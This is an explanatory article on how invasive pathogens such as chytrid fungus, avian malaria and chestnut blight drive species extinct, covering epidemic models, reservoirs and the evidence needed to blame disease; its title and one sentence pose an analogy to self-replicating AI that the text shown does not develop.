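# Invasive diseases as causes of extinction: chytrid fungus, avian malaria, chestnut blight and what they suggest about self-replicating AI

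## What are these diseases, and what counts as an extinction?

An invasive disease is an infectious disease that has reached a new region, usually because people moved the organism that causes it, and that spreads among animals or plants with little inherited defence against it. Most infectious diseases never threaten the survival of the species they infect, but a few invasive ones have eliminated once-common species from forests, streams and caves. One of the latest losses is the ʻakikiki, a small grey forest bird that lived only on the Hawaiian island of Kauaʻi. The conservation partnership Birds, Not Mosquitoes gives a population of 454 in 2018 in its species profile, *ʻAkikiki*. Maui Now's *New research links avian malaria to loss of ʻakikiki in the wild* (2026) reports that field biologists last saw a wild one on 29 August 2025 and that a new study strongly implicates avian malaria in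 the collapse.

### Pathogens, hosts and outbreaks

A pathogen is an organism or virus that causes disease in another organism, its host. In *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024) count not only the familiar viruses and bacteria but also fungi, single-celled parasites, mites and a contagious cancer whose cells pass from one Tasmanian devil to another. Some pathogens spread by touch or through water, while others need a vector, an animal that carries them from host to host. The southern house mosquito is a vector for avian malaria. It picks up the parasite when it bites an infected bird and passes it on when it bites another.

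A reservoir is a species, life stage or place that keeps a pathogen going while a more vulnerable host declines. Tadpoles are a reservoir for the chytrid fungus that kills adult frogs, because they can carry it in their mouthparts and survive. Cave walls can also be a reservoir if the pathogen survives there between winters. Much of Hawaiʻi's bird life is a reservoir for avian malaria. A study reported by UC Santa Cruz (2026) found that nearly all the bird species it covered, once infected, could pass on enough parasites to sustain transmission. A host that survives while infected is called tolerant, and it can pass a deadly infection to more vulnerable species nearby.

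An epizootic is an outbreak in animals, the counterpart of an epidemic in people. If the pathogen does not die out afterwards, the disease may become enzootic, meaning it persists at a fairly steady level. The same microbe can cause both. The bacterium *Pasteurella multocida* usually lives without causing symptoms in a large share of saiga, an antelope of Central Asia, but during spells of heat and high humidity it has killed up to 60% of the entire species, according to McCallum and colleagues. An enzootic disease can still be severe. Avian malaria is enzootic in the warm lowlands of Hawaiʻi, and several native birds now persist only at altitudes too cold for the parasite to spread.

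When an epizootic spreads across continents, it is a panzootic. The frog fungus is the outstanding case in wildlife.

### The five diseases

Most of the evidence comes from five diseases on how an introduced pathogen can wipe out a species or drive it from its range. Three infect animals on land or in fresh water, one infects birds on an island chain, and one infects a tree.

| Disease | Agent | Main victims | Region invaded | Arrival |
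|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian chytridiomycosis | *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* (Bd), a fungus | Frogs and toads | The Americas, Australia, parts of Europe | 20th century, at different times in different regions; first identification in the late 1990s |
| Avian malaria | *Plasmodium relictum*, a single-celled parasite | Hawaiian forest birds, above all honeycreepers | Hawaiʻi | Around 1900; its mosquito vector came as early as 1826 |
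| Chestnut blight | *Cryphonectria parasitica*, a fungus | American chestnut | Eastern North America | Probably the late 19th century; first noticed in 1904 |
| White-nose syndrome | *Pseudogymnoascus destructans*, a fungus | Hibernating bats | North America | 2000s; first detection in 2006 |
| Salamander chytridiomycosis | *Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans* (Bsal), a fungus | Salamanders and newts | Europe | By the early 2010s; first identification in 2013 |

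Several of these dates record when somebody noticed the disease, and a pathogen can do damage for years before that. Crawford‐Ash, Evans and colleagues (2025) describe this delay for frogs in *Evolution of research on global amphibian declines*. Biologists grew alarmed in the late 1980s, when species began vanishing from streams and forests that looked undisturbed. They spent much of the following decade studying ultraviolet radiation, pollution and habitat loss, which explained some local losses but left many others unexplained. Disease became the leading explanation for many of these only after researchers discovered Bd in the late 1990s.

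The five diseases kill in different ways. Bd releases swimming spores that settle in an amphibian's skin, through which the animal absorbs water and salts. A heavy infection upsets the salt balance of the blood until the heart stops. Bsal eats ulcers into the skin of salamanders. The malaria parasite damages a bird's red blood cells, causing anaemia and organ failure. The University of Hawaiʻi (2026) puts the death rate at 90% among infected ʻiʻiwi, a scarlet honeycreeper. The white-nose fungus grows on hibernating bats and repeatedly rouses them, so they burn the fat they need to last until spring. Chestnut blight enters through a wound in the bark and kills the living tissue beneath. Once the dead patch has ringed the trunk, everything above it dies, although the roots often survive.

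Each of these pathogens is more dangerous in some places than in others. Most of the world's birds tolerate malaria with limited harm to their numbers. Neddermeyer, Cassin-Sackett and colleagues note in *Evolution of Resistance to Avian Malaria Infection in an Endemic Hawaiian Honeycreeper* that honeycreepers had evolved for about seven million years without any blood parasites, and that the parasite's arrival brought widespread extinctions. European bats appear to have lived alongside the white-nose fungus for millennia, and Asian chestnuts live with the blight. These diseases become so lethal when a pathogen meets a host that is new to it, which is why the movement of animals, plants and soil by people matters so much in all five histories.

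### The grades of extinction

The standard record of which species are in danger is the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). Specialists use fixed criteria, such as population size, rate of decline and remaining range, to place each species in a category. The categories run from Least Concern through Near Threatened, Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered to Extinct in the Wild and Extinct. Species rated Vulnerable, Endangered or Critically Endangered count as "threatened". In July 2026 the list included 175,909 species, almost 50,000 of them threatened, according to Infobae's *Ya son casi 50.000 las especies amenazadas en la Lista Roja* (2026). Biologists have named about two million species, so most are not on the list.

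Under the IUCN (2001) criteria, a species is Extinct when there is "no reasonable doubt that the last individual has died". Direct evidence of the last death is rare, but it exists for *Partula turgida*, a Polynesian land snail whose last known members died in a captive colony at London Zoo. Pathologists traced their deaths to a microscopic parasite. McCallum and colleagues point out, however, that something other than the parasite had already removed the snail from its natural habitat.

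More often, nobody witnesses the last death. A species is then presumed Extinct if exhaustive surveys of its known and expected habitat, throughout its historic range and at the right times of day and year, have failed to find a single individual. The poʻouli, a honeycreeper from Maui, is an example. By the late 1990s three birds remained. Biologists captured the male for breeding, but he died in 2004, and nobody saw the two females again, according to Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2021). In 2021 federal scientists included the poʻouli among 23 species that they had given up hope of finding.

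The ʻakikiki belongs in a different category, extinct in the wild, which covers species that survive only in captivity or cultivation (the IUCN also allows for a naturalised population well outside the old range). In August 2026 the only known ʻakikiki were 29 birds in conservation centres on Maui and the Big Island. An unexplained illness had just killed 18 others, and initial tests had ruled out malaria and influenza, according to Maui News' *Probe continues into endangered ‘akikiki deaths* (2026). Such a species can still recover. Hunting had wiped out the wild Arabian oryx by the 1970s, but after decades of captive breeding and release, more than 1,200 mature animals live in the wild, according to Nitnaware's *Sei whale rebounds, once-extinct-in-the-wild Arabian oryx edges towards recovery* (2026).

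Local extirpation is the loss of a species from part of its range while it survives elsewhere. White-nose syndrome has caused this in several North American bat species, which have disappeared from particular caves or whole regions. News reports can obscure the distinction by using "extinct" for both local and global losses.

Functional extinction is the loosest of the terms, and it is not a Red List category. Ecologists usually use it to mean that a species survives but is too rare or stunted to play its former ecological role. The American chestnut is the classic example. Old root systems still send up shoots, but the blight kills most of them before they mature, so the tree no longer fills the canopy or feeds animals with its nuts. Conservation biologists also use the phrase for a population too small to recover unaided. Lisa Crampton, who leads the Kauaʻi Forest Bird Recovery Project,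 told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2024) that the threshold was ten females and that the ʻakikiki had fallen below it. The two meanings don't always apply to the same species, since the chestnut still has a great many living stems, while the ʻakikiki had a handful of living birds.

### Why a declaration takes so long

Confirming that a species is extinct takes a long time, because a frog that calls on a few wet nights a year, or a bird that lives high in a remote swamp forest, can escape several surveys in a row. The IUCN therefore asks for searches over a period that suits the species' life cycle. Researchers can still be wrong about a loss. Hawaiʻi DLNR's *Year of the Forest Birds Marked Changes for Birds* (2024) reports that a kiwikiu, another honeycreeper, was still turning up in the forest on Maui years after researchers thought it had vanished because of disease. Declaring a species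 extinct too early can end the searches, funding and legal protection that any survivors would need.

So species are often listed as Extinct long after they disappear. The slender-billed curlew, a migratory shorebird, entered the category in October 2025, thirty years after it was last recorded in Morocco. The same update added a relative of the ebony tree that nobody had recorded since the early 1850s, according to IUCN's *Arctic seals threatened by climate change, birds decline globally* (2025). Biologists last saw Australia's mountain mist frog in 1990, and it was listed more than three decades later. Of the 15 animals added in July 2026, most had disappeared decades earlier, according to Artensterben, a website that tracks extinctions. Assessors can tag a Critically Endangered species "Possibly Extinct" if it is probably gone but has not met the standard for Extinct.

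This lag matters for disease because chytridiomycosis and white-nose syndrome did much of their known damage within the past fifty years, about as long as it can take to declare a species extinct. Counting only species formally listed as Extinct therefore misses some of the extinctions these diseases caused, while counting every species that has gone unseen for a while includes some that are still alive. Much of the disagreement over the diseases' toll starts with the choice between these counts.

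### Harm without a target

Introduced predators and competitors have also destroyed many native species, and their effects are easier to picture. A rat searches for nests and eats the eggs, and a competitor takes the food or nesting holes that another animal needs. A pathogen such as a fungus or a malaria parasite, however, has no aim, and its spread depends on which strains happen to leave the most copies. The host's death is a by-product of the pathogen's growth and often limits its spread, since a dead bird no longer infects mosquitoes.

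The other difference is that a pathogen depends on the bodies it harms for food, habitat and a way to reach the next host. This dependence often protects the host species, because as hosts die, the pathogen runs out of places to live before the last of them is gone. Extinction occurs when something breaks the dependence, most commonly a reservoir.

Estimates of how many extinctions disease has caused vary widely. Smith and colleagues could attribute only 31 of 833 animal and plant extinctions, less than 4%, to infectious disease. McCallum and colleagues cite that count in their review, but they also attribute more than 70 extinctions and the endangerment of about 500 species to Bd alone. The figures differ partly because they rest on different standards of evidence, and partly because disease is easy to overlook: pathogens are hard to detect, few people were looking for them, and a species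 in decline usually faces several threats at once. For eight Hawaiian forest birds on a list of lost species, Audubon named forest destruction and invasive predators as causes alongside malaria. Habitat loss is still the leading threat to amphibians, 41% of which are threatened, according to Crawford‐Ash and colleagues.

These pathogens have eliminated species without hunting them, competing with them or opposing them in any way. The other question is whether this depends on peculiarities of fungi, parasites and their hosts, or on features that anything able to copy itself might share.

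## How can a disease outlast the species it kills?

A pathogen that depends on a single host species usually disappears before the host does, because each infected animal finds fewer others to infect as the population shrinks. In *Mechanisms of disease‐induced extinction*, De Castro and Bolker (2005) point out that the simplest single-host models always give this result, then review what has to change in those models before a disease can drive a species extinct.

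### The textbook model

The standard model of an epidemic divides a population into susceptible hosts, which are healthy but can catch the disease, infected hosts, and hosts that have died or recovered. Suppose that the disease kills every host it infects. If S is the number of susceptible hosts and I the number of infected ones, then:

dS/dt = −βSI

dI/dt = βSI − δI

The first equation gives the rate at which healthy hosts catch the disease. That rate depends on SI, the number of possible pairs of one healthy and one infected host, and on β, which measures how readily the disease passes between them. The second equation adds those new cases to the infected group and subtracts deaths. Infected hosts die at rate δ, so they live for 1/δ days on average.

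The number of infected hosts grows only while βS is larger than δ, so the number of susceptible hosts must be above δ/β, the threshold density. One infected host in a healthy population of S(0) infects βS(0) others a day for 1/δ days, so the basic reproduction number, R0, is βS(0)/δ. If R0 is below 1, the population is already under the threshold and the disease cannot cause an epidemic.

Even when R0 is above 1, an introduction can fail by chance, for instance if the first infected animal dies before it meets another. The probability that a single case starts an epidemic is roughly 1 − 1/R0, so at R0 = 2 about half of introductions fail. *When chytrid fungus invades* (Wilber, Johnson and Briggs, 2018) describes populations of mountain yellow-legged frogs in which surveys detected Bd and later found it gone, with no epizootic in between.

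### Why deaths continue below the threshold

In a hypothetical valley of 1,000 animals, none are born and none recover. The disease kills in ten days on average (δ = 0.1 per day) and β is 0.0002 per day, so R0 is 2 and the threshold is 500. The outbreak peaks when the number of healthy animals falls to 500, but about 153 animals are infected at that point, and they go on infecting others before they die.

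To find out how many animals escape, divide the first equation by the death rate, δI. If D is the number of deaths so far, this gives dS/dD = −(β/δ)S, so the healthy population shrinks exponentially as deaths accumulate. When the epidemic is over, everyone who caught the disease is dead. The fraction s that never caught it therefore satisfies the final-size relation:

s = exp(−R0(1 − s))

At R0 = 2 the solution is about 0.203, or 203 survivors. At R0 = 5 there are about 7.

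| R0 | Threshold | Infections after the peak | Survivors out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 667 | 250 | 417 |
| 2 | 500 | 297 | 203 |
| 5 | 200 | 193 | 7 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | Fewer than 1 |

Epidemiologists call the infections after the peak the overshoot. *Fundamental Bound on Epidemic Overshoot in the SIR Model* (Nguyen, Ozbay and colleagues, 2023) proved that in this model the overshoot never exceeds about 29.8% of the population, a maximum reached when R0 is about 2.15. A more contagious disease kills more hosts in total, but it infects most of them before the peak. The paper also compared the model with the first wave of COVID-19 in Manaus, Brazil, where control measures were weak. The model predicted an overshoot of 29%, and antibody surveys implied 30%. The match is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had to choose when the wave ended.

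Overshoot alone can destroy a population if the disease is contagious enough. Maslov and Sneppen (2017), in *Severe population collapses and species extinctions in multi-host epidemic dynamics*, expect local extinction when the predicted number of survivors falls below one. That requires an R0 of about 7 for 1,000 hosts and about 14 for a million hosts at the same density. Measles and smallpox can have an R0 above 10 in people with no immunity, but neither kills everyone it infects. A very deadly pathogen also tends to have a lower R0, because its hosts have less time to infect others. In the equations, doubling the death rate δ halves R0.

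For most diseases, then, the textbook model predicts a crash with some survivors. Their fate depends on the force of infection, the rate at which each healthy host catches the disease. In the textbook model it equals βI, so it falls to zero when the last infected host dies. Wilber and colleagues' general condition for extinction is that the force of infection must not fall to zero as infected hosts become scarce.

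### When scarcity does not slow the spread

The textbook model assumes density-dependent transmission. If half the hosts disappear, each remaining host has half as many contacts. Under frequency-dependent transmission, each host has the same number of contacts regardless of population size, and its risk depends only on the share of hosts that are infected. The term βSI becomes β′SI/N, where N is the number of living hosts and β′ is a new transmission rate. R0 is then β′/δ, which doesn't depend on population size, so there is no threshold.

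Sexually transmitted infections are the usual example, because an individual's number of partners does not keep rising as the population gets denser. *Compartmental Epidemiological Models* (2026) notes that in a population of constant size, the two kinds of transmission are mathematically equivalent apart from the scale of β. Data from a disease that kills few hosts may therefore not reveal which kind is occurring. The difference appears when the population shrinks, which is when it matters for extinction.

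If transmission is frequency-dependent and R0 is above 1, no animal survives. The ratio of infected to healthy hosts, I/S, grows at the constant rate β′ − δ. This follows from the formulas in *Exact Solution to a Dynamic SIR Model* (2018), which solves a version of the SIR model proposed by the statistician Norman Bailey. With the same ten-day disease and an R0 of 2, the ratio doubles about every seven days, whether the valley holds 1,000 animals or ten. Eventually every remaining animal is infected and dies.

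Devil facial tumour disease, a contagious cancer of Tasmanian devils, is the best-known candidate for this mechanism. It spreads through bites, many of them during mating, and devils keep fighting and mating even when few are left. Some local populations have fallen by up to 90%. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, a 2006 paper on the disease, judged a reservoir unlikely but found that the cancer could still eliminate its only host if transmission was frequency-dependent. According to *Slow-fast dynamics in a planar parasite–host model with an extinction singularity* (2026), some later studies predicted extinction, while others expect devils and tumour to coexist at low density, with devils maturing earlier and often breeding only once.

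The mathematical result also assumes that contact rates don't fall as the population shrinks, which cannot hold at very low numbers. A handful of devils scattered across Tasmania would sometimes fail to find one another, however inclined they were to fight or mate. Frequency-dependent transmission can bring a population close to zero, but extinction may also require chance or some other threat.

Experiments show that it is hard to guess from a disease's route of spread whether its transmission depends on population density. *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling* reviews several. In one, researchers varied the density of white campion, a wildflower, and the share of plants infected with a smut fungus. Insects delivered more of the fungus as the infected share rose, but density made no difference, as theory predicts for a disease with a vector. However, a sexually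 transmitted mite of ladybirds spread faster at high density, because crowded ladybirds mated with more partners.

The evidence suggests that Bd transmission depends on host density. In an experiment that Wilber and colleagues describe, researchers put five infected tadpoles into each of 16 enclosures with healthy adult frogs at four different densities, and tested the animals over 74 days. A density-dependent model fitted the results better than a frequency-dependent one. In *Dynamics of Chytridiomycosis during the Breeding Season in an Australian Alpine Amphibian*, Brannelly, Hunter and colleagues (2015) compared two populations of the alpine treefrog, one 90 times as dense as the other. Infection was about 3.5 times as common at the denser site, though the sites may differ in many other ways. If Bd spreads mainly in this way, it should fade out as frogs become scarce, so the extinctions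 it has caused need another explanation.

### When another species keeps the disease going

A disease can outlast the species it kills if it also lives in a reservoir, a species that tolerates the infection. In the textbook model, the 203 survivors in the valley are safe because the infection has gone and there are too few of them to support a new outbreak. Now suppose that a tolerant species shares the valley and infects 1% of the survivors every day. After t days, 203 × 0.99^t are left, which is fewer than one after about 530 days.

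The calculation leaves out infections that survivors pass to each other, which would speed up the decline. Twice as many survivors would last only about 69 days longer, because each animal's risk comes from the other species and stays the same however few survivors remain.

Maslov and Sneppen modeled how a second host species affects the first epidemic. In one simulation, the disease had an R0 of 5 within each of two equally abundant species but could pass between them in only one direction. In the species that passed it on, about 7 of every 1,000 members survived. In the species that received it, only about 5 of every 100,000 survived, because they could catch the disease from both species.

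The victim species does not have to be able to sustain the disease by itself. Maslov and Sneppen also set the disease's reproduction number within that species at 0.1, far too low to cause an outbreak on its own, and still found collapses large enough to cause extinction when the disease spread widely in the other species. They had in mind Ebola, which fruit bats can carry with little harm. Ebola outbreaks in central Africa in 2002 and 2003 killed 90–95% of the gorillas in affected populations. The danger is greatest when the reservoir species is abundant and stays infectious for a long time.

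Avian malaria can outlast a rare honeycreeper species because mosquitoes can also pick up the parasite from much more common birds. The honeycreeper's risk of infection therefore barely falls as its own population shrinks.

A disease may almost always need a reservoir to drive a species completely extinct. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* reported no known case of a pathogen restricted to one host driving that host extinct. De Castro and Bolker compared theory with field studies and found that reservoirs and small populations were the two factors the studies cited most often.

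### When the pathogen survives outside the host

Some pathogens can survive in water or soil until they reach a new host. Bd spreads by swimming spores called zoospores. Wilber and colleagues report that these can survive for up to seven weeks in sterilised lake water and twelve weeks in sterilised wet sand. They probably last less long in a living pond, where tadpoles and water fleas eat them and other microbes compete with them. But they can still infect animals through the water. In a field experiment in an alpine lake, midwife toads that researchers kept away from infected toads still caught the fungus.

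This persistence could help Bd spread even when it kills its hosts quickly. *Living with the pathogenic chytrid fungus* modelled the disease in harlequin toads, which die so soon after infection that they pass on little of it. In the simulations, Bd was unlikely to establish itself unless its zoospores survived for several days outside adult toads, but if the zoospores survived for too long, they could drive the toads to extinction.

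Culling hosts can slow a density-dependent disease, and wildlife managers have considered it. But in simulations of mountain yellow-legged frogs, culling did little to prevent extinction, because the remaining frogs could still catch Bd from zoospores in the water.

It is still uncertain how much the zoospores contribute to extinctions in the wild, partly because Bd can also persist in tolerant hosts. Persistence also doesn't always doom a population. In a model of midwife toads on Mallorca that Wilber and colleagues discuss, a highly virulent strain of Bd caused a steep decline but tended to die out before the toads did. The fungus that causes white-nose syndrome can also survive without its hosts, in caves that have no bats.

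### When few hosts remain

Real populations come in whole animals, but the equations allow a population to fall to 0.7 of an animal and then recover. An epidemic with an R0 of 5 leaves about seven survivors from 1,000 hosts, but on average fewer than one from 100 hosts living at the same density. Even a group of seven can die out because of a hard winter or because all the survivors are male. So a disease that a widespread species would survive can wipe out a species that hunting or habitat loss has already reduced to a small population. One outbreak killed the last known *Partula turgida* snails, because they all lived in the same colony.

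Small populations do have one advantage, because the pathogen can die out in them by chance. *The effect of seasonal birth pulses on pathogen persistence* traces this idea to studies of measles, which tended to disappear from smaller communities. Balstad and Baskett (2026), in *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue*, found the same effect in simulated animal populations, but larger populations still went extinct less often, even though they had bigger outbreaks.

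### What births, recovery and evolution change

Births let a population rebuild, but they also supply new hosts for the disease. If both host and pathogen survive the first crash, the disease can become enzootic, with each infected host infecting one other on average. When births are slow, the number of susceptible hosts then settles near S(0)/R0. For the valley at R0 = 5, that is about 200 animals, far more than the seven left after the first epidemic. In a laboratory experiment that Maslov and Sneppen cite, bacteria infected with a virus fell to about a hundred-thousandth of their original number, then slowly recovered to about a tenth of it.

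The first outbreak is often the most dangerous time. If the population survives it, how fast it breeds becomes more important. A reservoir that fatally infects 1% of animals a day kills about 97% of them in a year, and the survivors would have to multiply 39-fold every year to keep the population stable. When two species share an enzootic disease, the slower breeder is more likely to die out.

Recovery can make an even larger difference. If half the infected animals in the valley recovered with lasting immunity, an epidemic with an R0 of 5 would leave about 500 alive. Recovery without immunity gives less protection, because an animal can catch the disease again and die.

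A host population can also evolve tolerance, or resistance that limits or clears the infection. Balstad and Baskett compared the two by simulating populations in which a single gene gave protection, running each combination of settings 2,500 times. Tolerance rescued populations more often than resistance that blocked infection. A reservoir generally raised the risk of extinction, but it also made rescue by evolution more common, because the disease kept returning and favouring protected animals. Without a reservoir, populations usually recovered because the disease died out.

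In Balstad and Baskett's model, a tolerance gene that greatly reduced fertility sometimes made extinction slightly more likely in populations with no reservoir, because tolerant animals kept the disease going and the population stayed small for longer. Balstad and Baskett think such cases are probably rare. The pathogen in their model also doesn't evolve, whereas a real one could evolve in response. Still, the main result agrees with what biologists have seen in some recovering frog populations, where tolerance has spread and Bd is still present.

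### Why hosts with no previous exposure fare worst

In a population that has lived with a disease for a long time, some animals are usually immune. At R0 = 2, immunity in half the population is enough to prevent an epidemic. Earlier outbreaks will also have removed many of the most vulnerable family lines, so a smaller share of infected animals die.

When a pathogen is new, no individual has acquired immunity and the population has had no time to evolve resistance or tolerance, as McCallum and colleagues explain. Almost every animal is susceptible and a large share of infections are fatal, which is close to the worst case in the equations. Evolution may not save the population, because it can only spread protective genes that some animals already carry or that arise by mutation while enough animals are still alive. Balstad and Baskett name bighorn sheep, Spanish ibex and black-footed ferrets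 among the animals that have lost local populations to disease.

The risk is greater on islands, where species have often been isolated from mainland diseases for a very long time and populations are small to begin with. Introduced animals can bring any missing part of a disease cycle, whether the pathogen, its vector or a reservoir host. In Hawaiʻi the mosquito came first, so the malaria parasite already had a way to spread when it arrived.

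## What would prove that disease caused an extinction?

To prove that a disease caused an extinction, researchers have to show that the pathogen was present during the decline, that it killed enough individuals to explain the decline, and that the species would probably have survived without it. In *Disease and the dynamics of extinction*, McCallum (2012) notes that relatively few past extinctions can be attributed to disease with certainty, but that firm evidence is extremely difficult to gather in retrospect. The shortage of proven cases could therefore reflect missing evidence as much as a lack of lethal diseases.

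### Why the evidence is hard to find

Once a species is extinct, nobody can infect a healthy member to see whether it dies. Much of the evidence disappears before then. Fancourt describes this problem in *Diagnosing species decline*, a review of the decline of the eastern quoll, a small Australian marsupial predator. Conservation managers can often measure only the threats that act on the remaining animals, and those may be unrelated to whatever caused the earlier losses.

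Museum specimens can preserve traces of a pathogen, but collectors kept very few specimens of some extinct species, and DNA breaks down after death. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* (MacPhee and Greenwood, 2013) explains that a sample usually contains much less of the pathogen's genetic material than of the host's, so a test can miss a real infection. Some viruses, including distemper, store their genes in RNA, which is unlikely to survive in a museum skin or bone.

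In many cases, including the frogs that vanished before Bd was discovered, nobody was looking for the right pathogen. Other threats also tend to arrive with a disease. A ship that brings a new pathogen to an island may bring rats, cats and settlers too. If the native animals disappear over the next ten years, the timing fits all of these explanations equally well.

### Sole cause, main cause and last blow

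If forest clearance reduces a bird species from 10,000 to 200 and a disease outbreak then kills the rest, disease completes the extinction, but clearance accounts for 98% of the loss. If the outbreak comes first and kills 9,800 birds, and introduced cats eat the last 200, disease is the main cause even though it killed none of those 200. Disease would be the sole cause only if it reduced the species from 10,000 to zero with the forest intact and no cats present.

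A post-mortem can show whether disease killed the last animal, but not what killed the other 9,800. To show that disease was the main cause of the extinction, researchers need population counts and infection records from the whole decline. To show that it was the only cause, they also have to rule out every other threat, which is rarely possible.

Even with a complete record, people may disagree about the cause. In the first example, the 200 birds might have lived on indefinitely in the remaining forest. If so, clearance caused most of the deaths, but the species would have survived without the disease. Someone who counts deaths will blame clearance, while someone who asks what would have saved the species could blame either. McCallum and colleagues include major declines in their review whether or not disease killed the last animals, so they count more cases than someone who requires that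 it did.

A disease can eliminate a species it doesn't infect. MacPhee and Greenwood give the example of the eelgrass limpet, a small marine snail. A wasting disease killed so much seagrass on both sides of the Atlantic that every known population of the limpet collapsed.

### Standards of evidence

Koch's postulates are the classic test of whether a microbe causes a disease. A researcher finds the microbe in sick animals, isolates it and grows it in the laboratory, uses it to make a healthy animal sick, and then recovers the same microbe from that animal. MacPhee and Greenwood point out that this is usually impossible in retrospect, and that the pathogen may even have disappeared with its host. Scientists had no live 1918 influenza virus to isolate, so they had to reconstruct it from genetic sequences in victims' tissue.

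In dose and mortality experiments, researchers expose groups of healthy animals to different amounts of a pathogen, keep an unexposed group for comparison, and record how many die. If they also know how heavily wild animals are infected, they can estimate how many of them the disease kills. For an extinct species, researchers can only test a living relative, which can be misleading. McCallum (2012) notes that the chytrid fungus Bd has a broad range of hosts but is highly pathogenic only to some populations of some species. A relative's response to infection therefore can't establish whether the pathogen caused the extinction.

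A disease can also kill many animals without reducing the population. If 100 young are born each year in a habitat with enough food for 20, and a disease kills 30 of them, the other 70 compete for the same food and 20 still survive. The disease causes a decline only if it kills animals that would otherwise have lived, or stops them from breeding.

Grogan, Peel and colleagues (2018), in *Is disease a major causal factor in declines?*, ask for evidence at two scales, the individual and the population, to find out whether a pathogen is a "component cause", meaning one of several factors that together produce a decline. They tried the framework on koalas, many of which carry chlamydia, a bacterial infection. They found that chlamydia contributes to deaths and sterility in individual koalas. At the population scale, they could say only that a role in the declines was possible, and that its importance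 compared with other threats probably varied from place to place. The question will be much harder to answer for an animal that nobody has seen for a century than for a living, popular one like the koala.

After an extinction, the population evidence most likely to remain is a record of where and when the animals died. According to McCallum and colleagues, the typical signs of a newly arrived pathogen are a rapid rise in the share of animals infected, obvious deaths, and spread outwards from the place of introduction. Habitat loss or hunting would not normally produce that pattern. An enzootic disease, which is constantly present in a population, is harder to recognise because it may not cause a wave of deaths. To measure its effect, researchers may have to treat some animals and compare them with untreated ones.

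| Evidence | What it can show | Possible after extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Koch's postulates | The microbe causes disease in an individual | No |
| Dose and mortality experiments | How many exposed animals die | Only in living relatives |
| Treating part of a wild population | Whether the disease is holding numbers down | No |
| Post-mortems on the last animals | What killed them | Yes, if someone kept the bodies |
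| Samples from before and during the decline | Whether infection appeared at the right time | Yes, if museums hold enough specimens |
| Dates and places of deaths | Whether losses followed the pathogen's spread | Yes, if people recorded them |

MacPhee and Greenwood also say that, to be a plausible suspect, a pathogen would need a reservoir species, the ability to infect the age groups on which the population depends, and a death rate of roughly 50–75%. They think a single outbreak would cause an extinction only under extreme conditions, and that repeated outbreaks over several years are much more likely to do so. Meeting these criteria doesn't prove that a disease was responsible, but blaming a disease that fails them requires a special explanation.

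### The last *Partula turgida*

The best-documented case of a disease killing the last known members of a species is *Partula turgida*, a snail from the island of Raʻiātea in French Polynesia. People had deliberately introduced a predatory snail, *Euglandina rosea*, to the region. *The Extinction of Partula on Moorea* (Murray, Murray and colleagues, 1988) reported that the predator had eliminated every wild species of *Partula* on that island. According to MacPhee and Greenwood, biologists already considered *P. turgida* extinct in the wild because of the same predator when they brought the last few known snails into captivity.

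Captive *Partula* populations crash from time to time. After one of these crashes, Cunningham and Daszak (1998), in *Extinction of a species of land snail due to infection*, examined the last *P. turgida* and concluded that a parasite had killed them. They identified it as a species of *Steinhausia*, a genus of microsporidians (single-celled parasites that live inside their hosts' cells). Other members of the genus kill freshwater snails. Cunningham and Daszak believed this was the first definitive report of an infectious disease causing a species' extinction. Schloegel and colleagues (2006) still counted it as the only proven example, although they argued that Bd had probably eliminated Australia's sharp-snouted day frog.

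MacPhee and Greenwood are more cautious about the snail. Nobody had tested the species for parasites while it was healthy, so *Steinhausia* may have been in the colony all along. The colony was also so small that something else could easily have destroyed it. In mussels and their relatives, *Steinhausia* infects the eggs and reduces fertility, but biologists know of no healthy wild population that it has seriously threatened. The post-mortems are strong evidence that disease killed the last snails, but the predator was the main cause of the species' decline.

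The snail may have been misidentified. Wikipedia's *Partula turgida* states that the captive animals were actually *Partula clarkei*, but gives no source for this. Wikipedia's *Partula clarkei* also describes that species' extinction as the first known to be caused by a parasite. A misidentification would change the name of the lost species but would not affect the post-mortem findings.

### The Christmas Island rats

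The best evidence for a disease wiping out a wild mammal comes from Christmas Island, an isolated island of 135 square kilometres in the Indian Ocean. Its two native rat species, Maclear's rat (*Rattus macleari*) and the bulldog rat (*R. nativitatis*), were both abundant when naturalists first collected them in 1887. Phosphate mining brought settlers in the 1890s, and the ship *Hindustan* probably brought black rats in 1899. Nobody saw either native species after 1905, and both were probably extinct by 1908.

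Shortly before Maclear's rat went extinct, people saw sick ones crawling along footpaths, and the normally nocturnal animals appeared in the daytime. The parasitologist H.E. Durham, working on the island, suspected trypanosomes, single-celled blood parasites, and thought fleas had carried them from the black rats to the native ones. He also described some rats as possible hybrids, so Maclear's rat might instead have disappeared by interbreeding with the black rats.

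A century later, Wyatt, Campos and colleagues tested both ideas on skin from 21 museum specimens (*Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island*, 2008). The supposed hybrids were black rats with unusual fur, so there was no sign of interbreeding. Six specimens contained trypanosome DNA. Five matched *Trypanosoma lewisi*, a common parasite of black rats, and the sixth differed by a small deletion.

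| Specimens | When collected | Number tested | Number with trypanosome DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulldog rats | Before black rats arrived | 3 | 0 |
| Maclear's rats | 1900–1903 | 6 | 2 |
| Black rats, including supposed hybrids | 1900–1902 | 12 | 4 |

Two laboratories confirmed the result for three of the six infected animals. For the other three, only one laboratory found the parasite, and only once. One of the two infected Maclear's rats is in the confirmed group, and Durham had described that rat as infected.

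The before-and-after comparison is weak. All its native rats from before 1899 are bulldog rats, and all the later ones are Maclear's rats, so the difference could be between species rather than dates. McCallum and colleagues describe specimens of both species from before and after black rats arrived, but Wyatt and colleagues report that no early Maclear's rats were available, and they tested no late bulldog rats. The early sample is also only three rats. Even if early bulldog rats tested positive at the later animals' rate of one in three, there would be a 30% chance that all three were negative.

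It is also unclear whether the infection was deadly to the native rats. Most black rats survive *T. lewisi*, although it can kill pregnant females or end their pregnancies. The native rats had probably lived without it for a very long time, so they may have been far more vulnerable, but nobody can now test this.

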